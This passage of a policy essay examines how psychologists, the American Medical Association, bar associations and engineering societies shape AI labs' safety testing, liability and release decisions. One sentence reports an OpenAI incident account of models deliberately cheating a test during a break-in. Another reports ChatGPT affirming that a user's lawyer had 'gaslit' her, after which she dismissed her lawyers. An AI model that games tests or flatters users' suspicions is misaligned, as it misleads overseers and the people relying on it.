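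The American Psychological Association acted early and persistently. It issued a health advisory on AI and teenagers in June 2025. Mitch Prinstein, one of its senior psychologists, testified beside Garcia and Adam Raine's father at a Senate hearing in September 2025. In November the association issued another advisory, on using chatbots for mental health, advising people not to rely on them as a substitute for a clinician and calling for laws against chatbots that impersonate one. This advisory came after OpenAI's October update, so it cannot have caused the update. In September 2026, the association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026) described psychologists as still "pushing for safeguards".

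The legal argument in the association's first letter was not entirely new, because the Texas families had already objected to unlicensed therapist characters. But the association added authority. A chatbot company can dismiss a plaintiff's lawyer as self-interested more easily than it can dismiss the country's main body of psychologists, and a legislator who wants to ban chatbots from posing as therapists will want psychologists' support. This authority probably helped the state bills more than it changed anything inside a lab. The laws on false credentials follow the association's complaint closely, while OpenAI's new tests deal mainly with how a model responds to someone in crisis, which was the subject of the lawsuits.

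OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians, but it chose them, asked the questions and decided what to publish. In October 2025 it also appointed an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, and said it would remain responsible for its own decisions. A psychologist who advises OpenAI has a professional duty to give honest advice, and can resign if the company ignores it. The American Psychological Association did not appoint these advisers and cannot recall them. It can make rules for its own members, as it did when it barred them from national security interrogations, but OpenAI could replace a member who left with any of thousands of other clinicians.

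Individual advisers have some advantages over an association. A lab can consult them within days, and they do not need to agree on a common position or worry about what AI will do to therapists' incomes. They can probably improve a marking scheme as much as any committee could. But they have no way to make a lab follow their advice, such as a contract that makes a release depend on an independent panel's approval.

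OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the release document for an August update to ChatGPT, reports that one of the two new models did significantly worse than its predecessor on the simulated self-harm conversations. OpenAI released it anyway, explaining that a trial with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses and that it would keep watching after the launch. The decision may have been reasonable, since OpenAI designs the simulations to be much harder than ordinary use, but no clinician or outside body had the power to overrule it.

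### From crisis conversations to release decisions

Mental health tests mostly concern product safeguards, but they happen before release, and the results could in principle delay a model. The pressure on chatbot companies has therefore affected a lab's work at an earlier stage than the actors' statement on Sora, which concerned filters on a product already in use.

OpenAI nevertheless separates these tests from its procedures for catastrophic risk. In the GPT-5.6 document, the self-harm results appear under "Safety", while a separate section on the Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold in biology must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The document gives no equivalent threshold for self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November,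 lists the same three categories of severe risk.

A psychologists' association could ask OpenAI to add a fourth category, for mental health, to its framework. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so a model that made suicide even slightly more likely among those already at risk might cause thousands of deaths. OpenAI could reply that the framework is for new capabilities that might cause a sudden disaster, and that ordinary product testing suits a harm it can measure and correct as it goes. The association's expertise would be relevant to that argument, but not to one about malware. If the association won, mental health results would formally count in release decisions, but the tests for weapons and cyberattacks would not change.

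Some of the testing methods could be useful for those other risks. For Transluce's evaluation, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind provided access that outside testers do not usually have, including a way to compare the consumer chatbots with the versions that software developers use. Transluce found that the consumer versions were not generally safer, apart from their banners with helpline numbers. It has published a template of the legal agreements it signed with the three labs, which an evaluator of cybersecurity or biological risks could adapt.

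The psychologists had a small but definite part in this work. More than 30 clinical experts, including some from the American Psychological Association, helped Transluce define and validate the 14 behaviours it measured. They influenced how an outside organisation judges the labs' models, and the labs cannot change its criteria when a new model does badly. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) shows that a test can spread without being legally required. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all report results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. If the labs came to report Transluce's results in the same way, customers could at least see a poor score before choosing a model.

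## Physicians: who may practise and who pays for mistakes

A hospital can put pressure on an AI company by refusing to buy its products, which a clinician advising OpenAI cannot do. In 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of physicians in the United States, tried to set the terms on which hospitals and doctors use AI. In October it published a governance framework for AI agents and a liability framework, and in November it adopted a policy that no AI system can hold a physician's licence. It also proposed how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should oversee generative AI in medicine.

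The AMA is a voluntary association, so these documents don't bind hospitals, software vendors or labs unless a legislature, regulator or contract gives them force. They also differ in standing, because delegates from state and specialty medical societies vote on the AMA's policies, while its frameworks and issue briefs add detail to those policies.

### A licence for software

State medical boards, not the AMA, license doctors. An applicant needs a medical degree and hospital training and must pass a series of exams. The laws that set these conditions assume that the applicant is a person. Some politicians and companies want to change that. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution that a doctor submitted to the AMA's private practice section in March, gives three examples. There is a bill in Congress, H.R. 238, on letting FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs. The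 Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas, has drafted a model law for autonomous AI "providers". In Utah, the company Doctronic has permission to renew prescriptions without a doctor under a state pilot project.

Tyroch, an AMA member, wanted the association to draft its own model laws. One would stop AI from replacing doctors in prescribing and managing care, and another would stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from helping AI obtain independent licences. But the AMA's official position is the policy from its November meeting, which it announced under the headline *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

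Utah's pilot shows how a state could get round a ban on medical licences for AI. Doctronic's software has permission to do one of a doctor's tasks without a medical licence. A legislature could add other tasks one at a time, and the AMA would have to fight each addition.

Even a complete ban on AI practising medicine without a doctor would have little effect on a frontier lab. The lab could still sell the same model as a doctor's assistant, without changing how it trains or tests it.

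### FDA oversight and AI agents

The FDA can keep a medical device off the market until the manufacturer shows that it is safe and effective. Some software counts as a device, but in 2016 Congress exempted many programs that advise doctors, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. General-purpose chatbots usually don't count as devices either, because their makers do not sell them for diagnosing or treating disease.

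The AMA wants the FDA to oversee generative AI according to risk. Under its existing policy, which Tyroch reprints, scrutiny should depend on factors such as the intended use, the evidence of safety and the level of automation. A program that drafts appointment letters would therefore need much less evidence than one that chooses chemotherapy doses. The AMA also says that "voluntary compliance is not sufficient" for national rules on health care AI. It was writing about patient care, not about the labs' safety frameworks, which are mostly voluntary.

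*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the FDA is still considering whether it needs a new framework for AI devices. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current approach and avoid burdensome monitoring of products already on sale. If the AMA prevailed, a lab that sold a model for diagnosis might have to give the FDA evidence before release. That would constrain the lab's release decision, though the evidence would concern diagnoses rather than weapons or cyberattacks.

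The AMA's governance framework covers AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as ordering a blood test, reading the result and changing a prescription. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* that an agent should get more authority only as evidence supports it, and that four questions guide decisions about liability and licensure. A hospital might, for example, have an agent draft prescription renewals for doctors to approve. If the drafts matched the doctors' decisions for six months, the hospital could let the agent handle the safest renewals alone.

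That last step is in tension with older AMA policy. With few exceptions, the association wants a "qualified human" to be able to override an AI system's medical decisions, and it defines this person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. The greater the potential harm, the earlier it wants the physician to step in. An agent can earn authority under both documents only if a doctor can still intervene.

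### How the liability framework divides responsibility

The AMA's liability framework, released on October 29, builds on its governance guidance (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It gives physicians, AI developers and health care organisations distinct duties. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the framework's main argument is that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when so much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control.

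The underlying principle, AMA policy since 2019, is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know about a risk and prevent the harm. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi similarly argued that if the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply has to pay for it, that party has a reason to take precautions.

Under the AMA's policies, developers must make many disclosures to buyers, including where the training data came from, how the tool performed in the patients it is meant for, its known limitations, and how they will monitor it after sale. Developers of autonomous systems that screen, diagnose or treat patients must also accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses, carry insurance, and put this in their contracts.

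Health systems choose the tools and connect them to patients' records. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a tool in a way that prevents them from reducing the risk, the AMA wants that hospital or insurer to bear all the resulting liability.

Doctors remain responsible for their own judgement, but not for how a tool performs if they neither knew nor had reason to know of safety concerns about it. Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Legislation matters because a contract between a hospital and a vendor cannot take away a patient's right to sue the doctor.

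Contracts determine who pays in the end. In an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims, so a vendor can use one to make a hospital pay if a patient sues the vendor. The vendor may also limit its own liability to a year's fees. A hospital paying $200,000 a year could then recover no more than that, even after a much larger loss. The AMA's new framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

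The AMA had already opposed "gag clauses", which forbid customers from disclosing a product's flaws. It wants insurers to refuse to pay for any tool sold with one, and it wants whoever imposes or enforces the clause to be liable for any harm. Ending gag clauses could do more for safety than deciding who pays after an accident, since one hospital could warn others about a fault before it hurts their patients.

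### A wrong dose

Bettelheim reports that the AMA worries about AI recommendations that seem plausible but are based on incomplete laboratory results. Suppose a 74-year-old woman arrives at a hospital with a blood clot in her lung. The hospital uses a start-up's AI tool, which runs on a frontier lab's model. The tool recommends the standard dose of enoxaparin, a blood thinner that the kidneys clear. A test that morning showed her kidneys were failing, but the result never reached the tool. Her doctor approves the dose, she bleeds badly, and a jury values the harm at $1 million.

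Today she would probably sue the doctor and the hospital for malpractice. The jury would ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have checked her kidney function first. She would have a strong case, since the drug's label includes an instruction to reduce the dose for patients with severe kidney disease. The doctor's malpractice insurer would pay, or the hospital would if it employed the doctor.

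She could also sue the start-up, which would reply that its licence leaves the final decision to the doctor. Bettelheim describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death after heart screening in which this defence worked and the software developer escaped liability. If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the start-up, it might also have to pay the start-up's legal bills. The lab would probably pay nothing.

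Under the AMA's proposal, who pays would depend on what went wrong. If the tool recommended a dose without checking whether it had a kidney result, the start-up and its insurer should pay. The hospital should pay if managers knew its computer system had been dropping test results, or if it made doctors follow the tool's recommendation without letting them see the results. But if the screen showed a warning that the kidney result was missing, the doctor had reason to know of the problem and would still be liable.

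Several of these things could go wrong at once. A jury might assign 60% of the blame to the start-up, 30% to the hospital and 10% to the doctor, who would then owe $100,000 instead of the whole sum. That split would require expert evidence about the software, making the case slower and more expensive for the patient. The communication researcher Martin Hilbert told Bettelheim that courts also have to work out how to prove fault inside an opaque model.

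If a legislature protected the doctor but left the start-up's defence intact, the woman might receive nothing. The AMA is asking for both changes, but legislators could pass only the protection for doctors, which would be much easier to write.

### From a hospital's contract to an AI lab

The AMA's programme could affect a frontier lab through the same hospital. If the hospital refused the indemnification clause and insisted that the start-up cover losses from its own errors, the start-up's insurer would want to know how often such errors happen. The start-up would then ask the lab how often its model recommends a dose without essential information, and whether each new version does better or worse. A lab that wanted the business might test each version for this error and delay any that failed.

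Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor AI systems, because flaws in a "black box" are hard for a hospital to find. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* describes an eight-step guide from the AMA that includes vendor evaluation. Under AMA policy, buyers should "carefully consider" whether to deal with vendors that withhold evidence, but the association does not tell hospitals to reject them.

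A small hospital may have to take the vendor's terms or do without the tool. A group purchasing organisation, which negotiates for many hospitals at once, would have more bargaining power. The AMA must be careful about organising a refusal to buy. In 1990 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the AMA had illegally conspired to boycott chiropractors.

The start-up also has cheaper options than questioning the lab. It could buy more insurance and raise its prices, or program its tool to withhold any enoxaparin dose until it has a recent kidney result. The second option would protect patients well but leave the underlying model unchanged.

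If the start-up did ask for evidence, the lab could refuse. A start-up that paid Anthropic $3 million a year would account for about 0.01% of Anthropic's sales. A large hospital chain buying directly would matter more. OpenAI began selling a version of ChatGPT to hospitals in January 2026, and a hospital that buys it can make demands of OpenAI without going through a start-up.

The AMA has unusual power over medical vendors because it owns the CPT codes that American doctors use to bill for their services, and an AMA panel decides when to create new ones. A code for AI that examines photographs of the retina without a doctor's interpretation took effect in 2021. The AMA also wants insurers to pay only for clinical AI supported by high-quality evidence. Such rules could decide whether a diagnostic start-up survives, but a lab can sell subscriptions without a billing code.

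Doctors can also bypass the contract terms their hospital negotiated by consulting a chatbot through a personal account. In a 2026 AMA survey, 81% of physicians said they used AI in their work, about twice the share in 2023, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal.

The largest gap is patients' own use of chatbots. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. If the woman in the example asked it at home whether she could take ibuprofen with her blood thinner, no doctor would share the blame and no hospital could refuse a contract. Her remedy would be to sue OpenAI, as bereaved families have done over conversations about suicide. The AMA addresses its policy on this to clinicians, who it says should be ready to counsel patients about the limits of AI advice.

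Even if every step worked, the hospital would ask about errors that cost it money, such as a wrong dose that leads to a malpractice suit. It would have no commercial reason to ask for a test of whether the model can help someone make a pathogen, because that ability does not lead to a malpractice suit.

### Protecting patients or protecting doctors

Economists have long accused doctors of using licensing to protect their incomes. Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that the AMA restricted the supply of doctors and so raised the price of care. The AMA had also lost an antitrust case before the chiropractors' one, in 1943, when the Supreme Court upheld its conviction for obstructing a prepaid health plan in Washington, DC. A policy that only humans may hold medical licences protects doctors from competition by AI, which could be far cheaper.

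Another objection to the AMA's liability proposals is that, together with its other positions, they would protect its members whether or not they used AI. The AMA wants doctors to have the final say in almost every medical decision, but wants others to pay for many of the decisions that go wrong. It also opposes penalties for doctors who decline to use AI while standards remain unsettled. In 2022 it opposed a federal proposal on liability for discriminatory algorithms. The final rule requires doctors to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce such discrimination, which does not seem a heavy burden.

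Others in medicine put more responsibility on the doctor. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that a doctor who chooses to use AI is responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations. At an AMA panel covered by Medical Economics, a speaker named Curtis said physicians using AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and called for mandatory disclosure by developers.

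The AMA defends its position as a matter of patient safety. Its *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* describes AI as a tool that "complements human judgment". The AMA also argues that fear of liability slows the adoption of useful technology, and in its response to the White House's AI plan it called liability a top concern that makes doctors hesitate. The survey suggests that most doctors have overcome that hesitation, though using AI to write notes is much less risky than using it to choose a treatment.

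The AMA has a stronger case for making developers liable than for banning licences for AI systems. A doctor who cannot see what data a tool used is unlikely to catch its mistakes, and a developer that has to pay for them has a reason to fix the tool. A flat ban on licences would apply even if trials showed that an AI system handled some task better than doctors do, and patients in places with few doctors would lose the most. The AMA's own principle for agents, that their authority should depend on evidence, is a better rule.

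### Medical bodies and catastrophic risk

No major medical association appears to have adopted a policy on catastrophic risk from frontier models. The AMA's main AI policies cover problems such as bias, privacy, false answers and insurers' refusals to pay for care. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, adopted a position paper by Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care*. It addresses the use of AI in health care, not the risk that AI might help someone start a pandemic.

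Individual doctors have gone further. In a May 2023 article in *BMJ Global Health* on AI's threats to human health and existence, Frederik Federspiel and four colleagues called for a moratorium on self-improving artificial general intelligence until governments had regulated it effectively. Some of them were active in International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, but the article committed only the people who signed it. There is no evidence that it changed any lab's plans.

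That organisation's history suggests what doctors could add. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985 for spreading authoritative information about the effects of nuclear war. Its members could do this without understanding missile guidance, because they knew how many burns patients a city's hospitals could treat. Doctors have similar expertise on pandemics, and could tell legislators how quickly an engineered virus would fill intensive care units and what that implies about how much risk a lab should be allowed to take.

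The AMA has the budget to lobby for mandatory outside testing of models for biological risks. Its delegates could vote to support such testing, and its lobbyists could then press Congress to require it without waiting for a hospital, a vendor or an injured patient to act first.

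## Bar associations: duties on lawyers who buy AI and lawyers who work for labs

The American Bar Association, like the American Medical Association, is a voluntary body with no power over anyone's licence. But state courts have adopted most of the ethics rules it drafts, and a lawyer who breaks those rules can lose the right to practise. The rules matter to frontier labs because law firms buy the labs' products and the labs employ lawyers.

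### How a model rule becomes binding

The American Bar Association published its Model Rules of Professional Conduct in 1983, and every state now has its own version. The state's highest court normally adopts the rules, and an agency answerable to the court investigates complaints. In Florida that agency is the Florida Bar, which every lawyer in the state must join. Membership in the New York State Bar Association is voluntary, and court-appointed committees handle discipline in that state.

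Bar committees also publish ethics opinions on how they think the rules apply to new problems. These are only advisory, but following one gives a lawyer a good defence. Robert's *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (2026) describes a proposed opinion under which AI agents should never take depositions or negotiate claims. A Florida Bar committee was due to vote on it in the second week of December, with a final vote likely in the spring. Florida also has a binding rule, described in Inside Track's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*, under which a lawyer's signature on a pleading now counts as a statement that the lawyer has verified the legal authorities in it, including any that AI produced.

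### Formal Opinion 512

In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee published Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI. It applies existing rules, beginning with competence. A lawyer must understand what a tool does well and how it fails, but need not become an expert in AI, and must check the tool's work as closely as the task requires. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not have to review every contract, but a lawyer citing cases to a judge has to check each case.

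The duty of confidentiality covers everything a lawyer learns while representing a client. The committee worried about tools that learn from what users type, since one client's information might appear in an answer to someone else. Before entering client information into such a tool, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough. The committee also told lawyers to read a tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or consult someone who has.

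Partners must supervise the use of AI as they supervise junior staff and outside contractors. They should set a policy, train people to follow it and investigate the vendor. This includes finding out whether the vendor's promise of confidentiality is enforceable and whether the vendor will tell them about a security breach. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its delegates approved on October 31, include separate guidelines on supervising vendors and on AI agents.

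Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend. If an AI tool cuts drafting from four hours to 15 minutes and the lawyer spends an hour checking the result, the client pays for an hour and a quarter. New York's guidelines also bar lawyers from billing for the time it takes to learn a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. Alabama's bar raised a similar concern about inflated bills in a formal opinion, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*.

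A law firm could meet all these duties while buying from a lab that had never tested a model for dangerous capabilities. The duties protect clients and courts, and the vendor's practices matter only where they affect them.

### Client secrets and vendors' data terms

Lawyers' duty of confidentiality gives them a reason to refuse AI providers' ordinary consumer terms. A 2024 New York bar report told lawyers to get assurance that the provider will protect client data, according to Legal Dive. AI companies that sell to law firms had anticipated this. When Casetext launched CoCounsel, a legal assistant built on GPT-4, in March 2023, it promised that OpenAI would neither store customers' documents nor train on them.

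Courts have since given lawyers further reasons to read the terms. In May 2025 the magistrate judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, but the order did not cover customers with zero-retention agreements. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect and disclose them. New York City Bar authors quoted in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2026) have urged judges not to treat a provider's general terms as settling whether a conversation is confidential.

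There is no good evidence that Opinion 512 changed a lab's terms. OpenAI stopped training by default on data from its developer interface on March 1, 2023, almost 17 months before the opinion, and attributed the change to customer feedback. It launched ChatGPT Enterprise that August with a similar promise. Law firms wanted such terms, but so did banks and software companies with secrets to protect. In August 2025, a year after the opinion, Anthropic began asking consumers to let it train on their chats, but did not extend this to business customers' data. So the labs sell confidentiality to businesses that need it and have kept looser terms for everyone else, including lawyers who use personal accounts.

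Strict confidentiality can also reduce safety. OpenAI normally keeps data from its developer interface for up to 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. If a customer has zero retention, OpenAI can screen requests as they arrive but has much less to examine afterwards. A law firm is unlikely to plan a biological attack, but someone who stole its access key could try to, and would have the same privacy.

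### The 2023 resolution on AI developers

On February 6, 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, the American Bar Association's House of Delegates adopted a resolution urging AI developers to follow three guidelines. The House is the association's policy-making body and has 591 members, according to the association's *ABA House adopts host of new policies* (2023). *Resolution 604* (2023) says developers should keep their systems under "human authority, oversight, and control". It also says that people and organisations should be accountable for the harm their AI causes unless they took reasonable steps to prevent it, and that developers should document key decisions about the design and risk of their data sets, procedures and outcomes.

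The last guideline is the most relevant to frontier safety. If a lab had to record why it judged a model safe enough to release, a court could later examine its reasons. The association wanted courts to have that kind of evidence.

But the resolution does not bind developers. The labs do not belong to the association, which could only "urge" legislators to write the guidelines into law. The resolution doesn't change lawyers' own duties either, according to a footnote. A plaintiff could cite it as evidence of what a careful developer does, though "human oversight" is too vague to establish that a lab should have run a particular test. Microsoft and Google had already published similar principles, which the association's report quotes, so both companies could agree with the resolution without changing anything.

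The association also uses its AI policies in lobbying. ABA Journal's *Report from Governmental Affairs* describes the association's support for the NO FAKES Act, but that support follows more naturally from a 2025 policy on digital replicas than from the 2023 resolution.

### Chatbots and the unauthorised practice of law

Bar associations have sometimes enforced the laws against unlicensed practice themselves. In 1966 the Chicago Bar Association won a ruling that a real estate firm could not draw up deeds for its customers. In 1999 a Texas committee on unauthorised practice persuaded a federal judge to ban *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that filled in wills and leases. The Texas legislature exempted such software within months, provided it carried a clear notice that it was no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court threw out the ban.

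*Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in Chicago in March 2026, is one of the first cases to apply such laws to a chatbot. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the insurer's account. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and later asked her lawyer about reopening it, but he told her the release she had signed prevented this. She showed ChatGPT their correspondence and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT replied that he had. She then dismissed her lawyers and went to court with the chatbot's help. She filed 21 motions in the old case, then started a new one, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*.

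Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages (*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*), and a permanent injunction against ChatGPT giving individuals legal advice (AI Law Wiki, *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*). In May OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). The case was still pending in October.

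Nippon may have chosen the wrong statute. Illinois has had a law since 1917 against corporations providing legal services, but Kalish points out that the insurer sued under an older one written for unlicensed individuals. Nippon's other claims require knowledge or intent, which OpenAI argues a program that predicts words cannot have. Nippon replied by quoting OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face break-in, in which the company described its models as "hyperfocused" and taking deliberate steps to cheat a test.

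That tactic could harm frontier safety, because a lab whose frank incident report becomes evidence in an insurance dispute has a reason to make the next report vaguer. If Nippon won its injunction, by contrast, OpenAI would only have to add another product safeguard.

New York's Senate Bill S7263 would go further than the Illinois case by covering many professions. According to the law firm Dechert, it would stop chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws already forbid an unlicensed person to give, and would let users sue. In January 2026 a committee of the state bar association, speaking only for itself, supported the bill but asked for narrower, profession-specific rules. Its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) noted that the draft covered even interior design.

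The Consumer Technology Association, which represents over 1,200 companies, opposed the bill, according to Clark's *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance* (2026). *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) argued that the bill reached far beyond impersonation. The bill's last recorded action was its referral to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). The legislature's two-year term ends in December 2026, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

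A ban on false credentials is easier to defend than a ban on legal information. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get little or no legal help with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Unlike Dela Torre, who could have taken her lawyer's advice, a tenant facing eviction often has only a chatbot to consult.

### The lawyers inside the labs

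Bar guidance on AI has focused on lawyers who use it. Lawyers employed by OpenAI or Anthropic also have professional duties, which the companies cannot change the way they can change their own safety frameworks.

Under Model Rule 1.13, a company's lawyer represents the company and not its executives. If the lawyer knows that someone in the company is breaking the law, that the violation could reasonably be attributed to the company, and that it is likely to injure the company substantially, the lawyer must act, normally by taking the matter to a higher authority, and to the board if necessary. If the board fails to deal with a clear violation, the lawyer may tell outsiders, but only when substantial injury to the company is reasonably certain and only as much as is needed to prevent it.

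Rule 1.6 protects confidences more generally and has a separate exception for public safety. A lawyer may reveal what they reasonably believe necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm", even if the harm is not immediate. The association's example is a client that has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply, and people who drink the water may fall ill years later.

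These duties have mattered more to the labs since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, because skipping a promised test could now break the law.

### A skipped test

Suppose a lawyer at a large California lab is preparing the public report on a new model. The lab's framework requires a biological-weapons test before every release. An engineer tells her that a vice president cancelled the test to meet the launch date, but the draft report describes the test as complete.

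She has to establish the facts first, because the Model Rule applies only to what a lawyer knows. If the engineer is right, releasing the model would violate SB 53. The law's modest penalty would hardly injure the company, but a state investigation and the loss of major customers might, so she should assume the duty applies.

She could begin by asking the vice president to run the test, and she might not need to go further if he agreed and postponed the launch. If he refused, she would have to go to the general counsel or the chief executive, and then to the board if they did nothing. In any case, she must not help publish a report she knows is false.

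Anthropic's board usually learns of a release decision after it is made, but a lawyer could report a skipped test to the directors while they can still stop the launch.

If the board let the release go ahead, she would have fewer options. The Model Rules would probably not let her tell the state attorney general, because a skipped test means only that nobody knows how dangerous the model is. It does not by itself make substantial injury to the company reasonably certain or show that anyone will die. She would have a much better case for disclosure if the lab had run the test, found that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and released it without working filters. The rules therefore give a lawyer more freedom to expose a lab that ignores a bad result than one that avoids testing.

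California is stricter still. Its version of Rule 1.13 requires lawyers to report up the organisation but bars them from reporting outside it. The state's public-safety exception to confidentiality covers only criminal acts likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm, whereas SB 53 carries civil penalties. SB 53's whistleblower protections probably do not release a lawyer from the duty of confidentiality. She could resign and withdraw her name from documents she had approved, but she could not give the test records to a journalist or to METR.

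Once a company is listed on a stock market, federal rules in force since 2003 require the lawyers who advise it on securities matters to report evidence of a serious violation to the company's leadership. They may also tell the Securities and Exchange Commission, without the company's consent, if that is necessary to prevent substantial harm to the company or its investors. Anthropic's securities lawyers have been subject to these rules since at least its listing in November 2026. If the company had told investors that it tested every model before release, skipping a test might count as a serious violation. The commission maintains that its rules override stricter state rules, but a California lawyer could not be sure that a court would agree.

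A lawyer's disclosure has stopped a dangerous product before. In 1985 Roger Balla, general counsel of the medical supplier Gambro, objected to the company's plan to sell kidney dialysis equipment that did not meet federal standards. Gambro dismissed him, he told the Food and Drug Administration, and the agency seized the equipment. At the time, Illinois required lawyers to disclose a client's plans when this was necessary to prevent death or serious injury. But in 1991 the state's supreme court refused to let Balla sue over his dismissal, reasoning that he had been obliged to speak anyway. California's courts let in-house lawyers bring such suits if they can prove their case without revealing confidences. A lab lawyer would also face a problem that Balla did not, because SB 53 allows California to seek a penalty but not to seize a model.

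No lab lawyer is publicly known to have used these rules over a safety test. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no lawyer has done so, because a successful report to a board would normally stay confidential.

A bar association could clarify the duty by publishing an opinion on how Rule 1.13 applies to SB 53. It could also ask California's legislature to let lawyers disclose a skipped test once the board has refused to act. The main objection is that engineers might stop telling lawyers about such problems, and the lab would then lose a chance to fix them privately. New Jersey accepts that risk and requires lawyers to tell the authorities about a client's illegal act, even one that is not a crime, if the lawyers reasonably believe that it is likely to kill someone and that disclosure is necessary to prevent it.

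## Reaching the people who build the models: licences, codes and unions

A frontier lab may hire anyone to train an AI model, so an engineer who skips a safety test has no licence to lose, whereas a lawyer who helps the lab publish a false safety report can lose the right to practise law. Engineering societies tried to license software developers in the United States long before ChatGPT, but very few developers applied. Staff at Google DeepMind are now trying to organise instead, and will soon vote on whether a union should bargain for them.

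### The attempt to license software engineers

Texas has reserved the title "engineer" for licence holders since 1937, but by the 1990s many programmers there called themselves software engineers without a licence. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers made software engineering a licensed discipline. The board expected licensing to improve both the education of software developers and their work, according to *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, a 2002 paper by sceptics at the university. A 1999 bill in the Texas Legislature would have suspended the new licences until an advisory committee's recommendations took effect, but Texas kept them.

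The board asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help define what its exam should test. The two societies had worked together since 1993 to develop software engineering as a profession, with a code of ethics and an agreed body of knowledge. But the ACM's council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing, and in June 2000 the ACM left the societies' joint committee, which it thought had become preoccupied with the Texas request.

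*ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (White and Simons, 2002) gives the council's reasons. The only licence available was the Professional Engineer licence, which required candidates to study subjects that have little to do with software, such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The council also thought the field was too immature to guarantee that a licence holder could write reliable programs, and worried that the public would treat a licence as that guarantee.

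Other societies went ahead without the ACM. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), IEEE-USA and the Texas board joined a group that worked on a national exam. The group argued, NSPE reported, that the public needs some way to verify that engineers doing critical work are qualified. The exam opened in 2013, and 81 people took it in its first five sittings, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Only 19 registered for April 2018. NCEES, the national council that runs engineering exams, decided not to offer it after April 2019.

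Few developers took the exam because few needed to pass it. Most states have an "industrial exemption", which lets a company's employees do engineering work on its own products without a licence. An engineer can design a wing for Boeing without one, for example, whereas a licensed engineer has to sign and seal the plans for a new county bridge. The usual justification is that a manufacturer can be held liable in court for its products, and aircraft makers also answer to federal inspectors.

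California's exemption expressly covers research and development companies. Even if the state offered a software licence, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep hiring unlicensed staff until the legislature narrowed the exemption.

### What a code of ethics can do

A computing society has no licence to revoke, so it can discipline only its own members. The IEEE's code of ethics requires members to put public safety first and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. The ACM's code, last revised in 2018, is more specific about AI. Under it, members should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it often or not deploy it.

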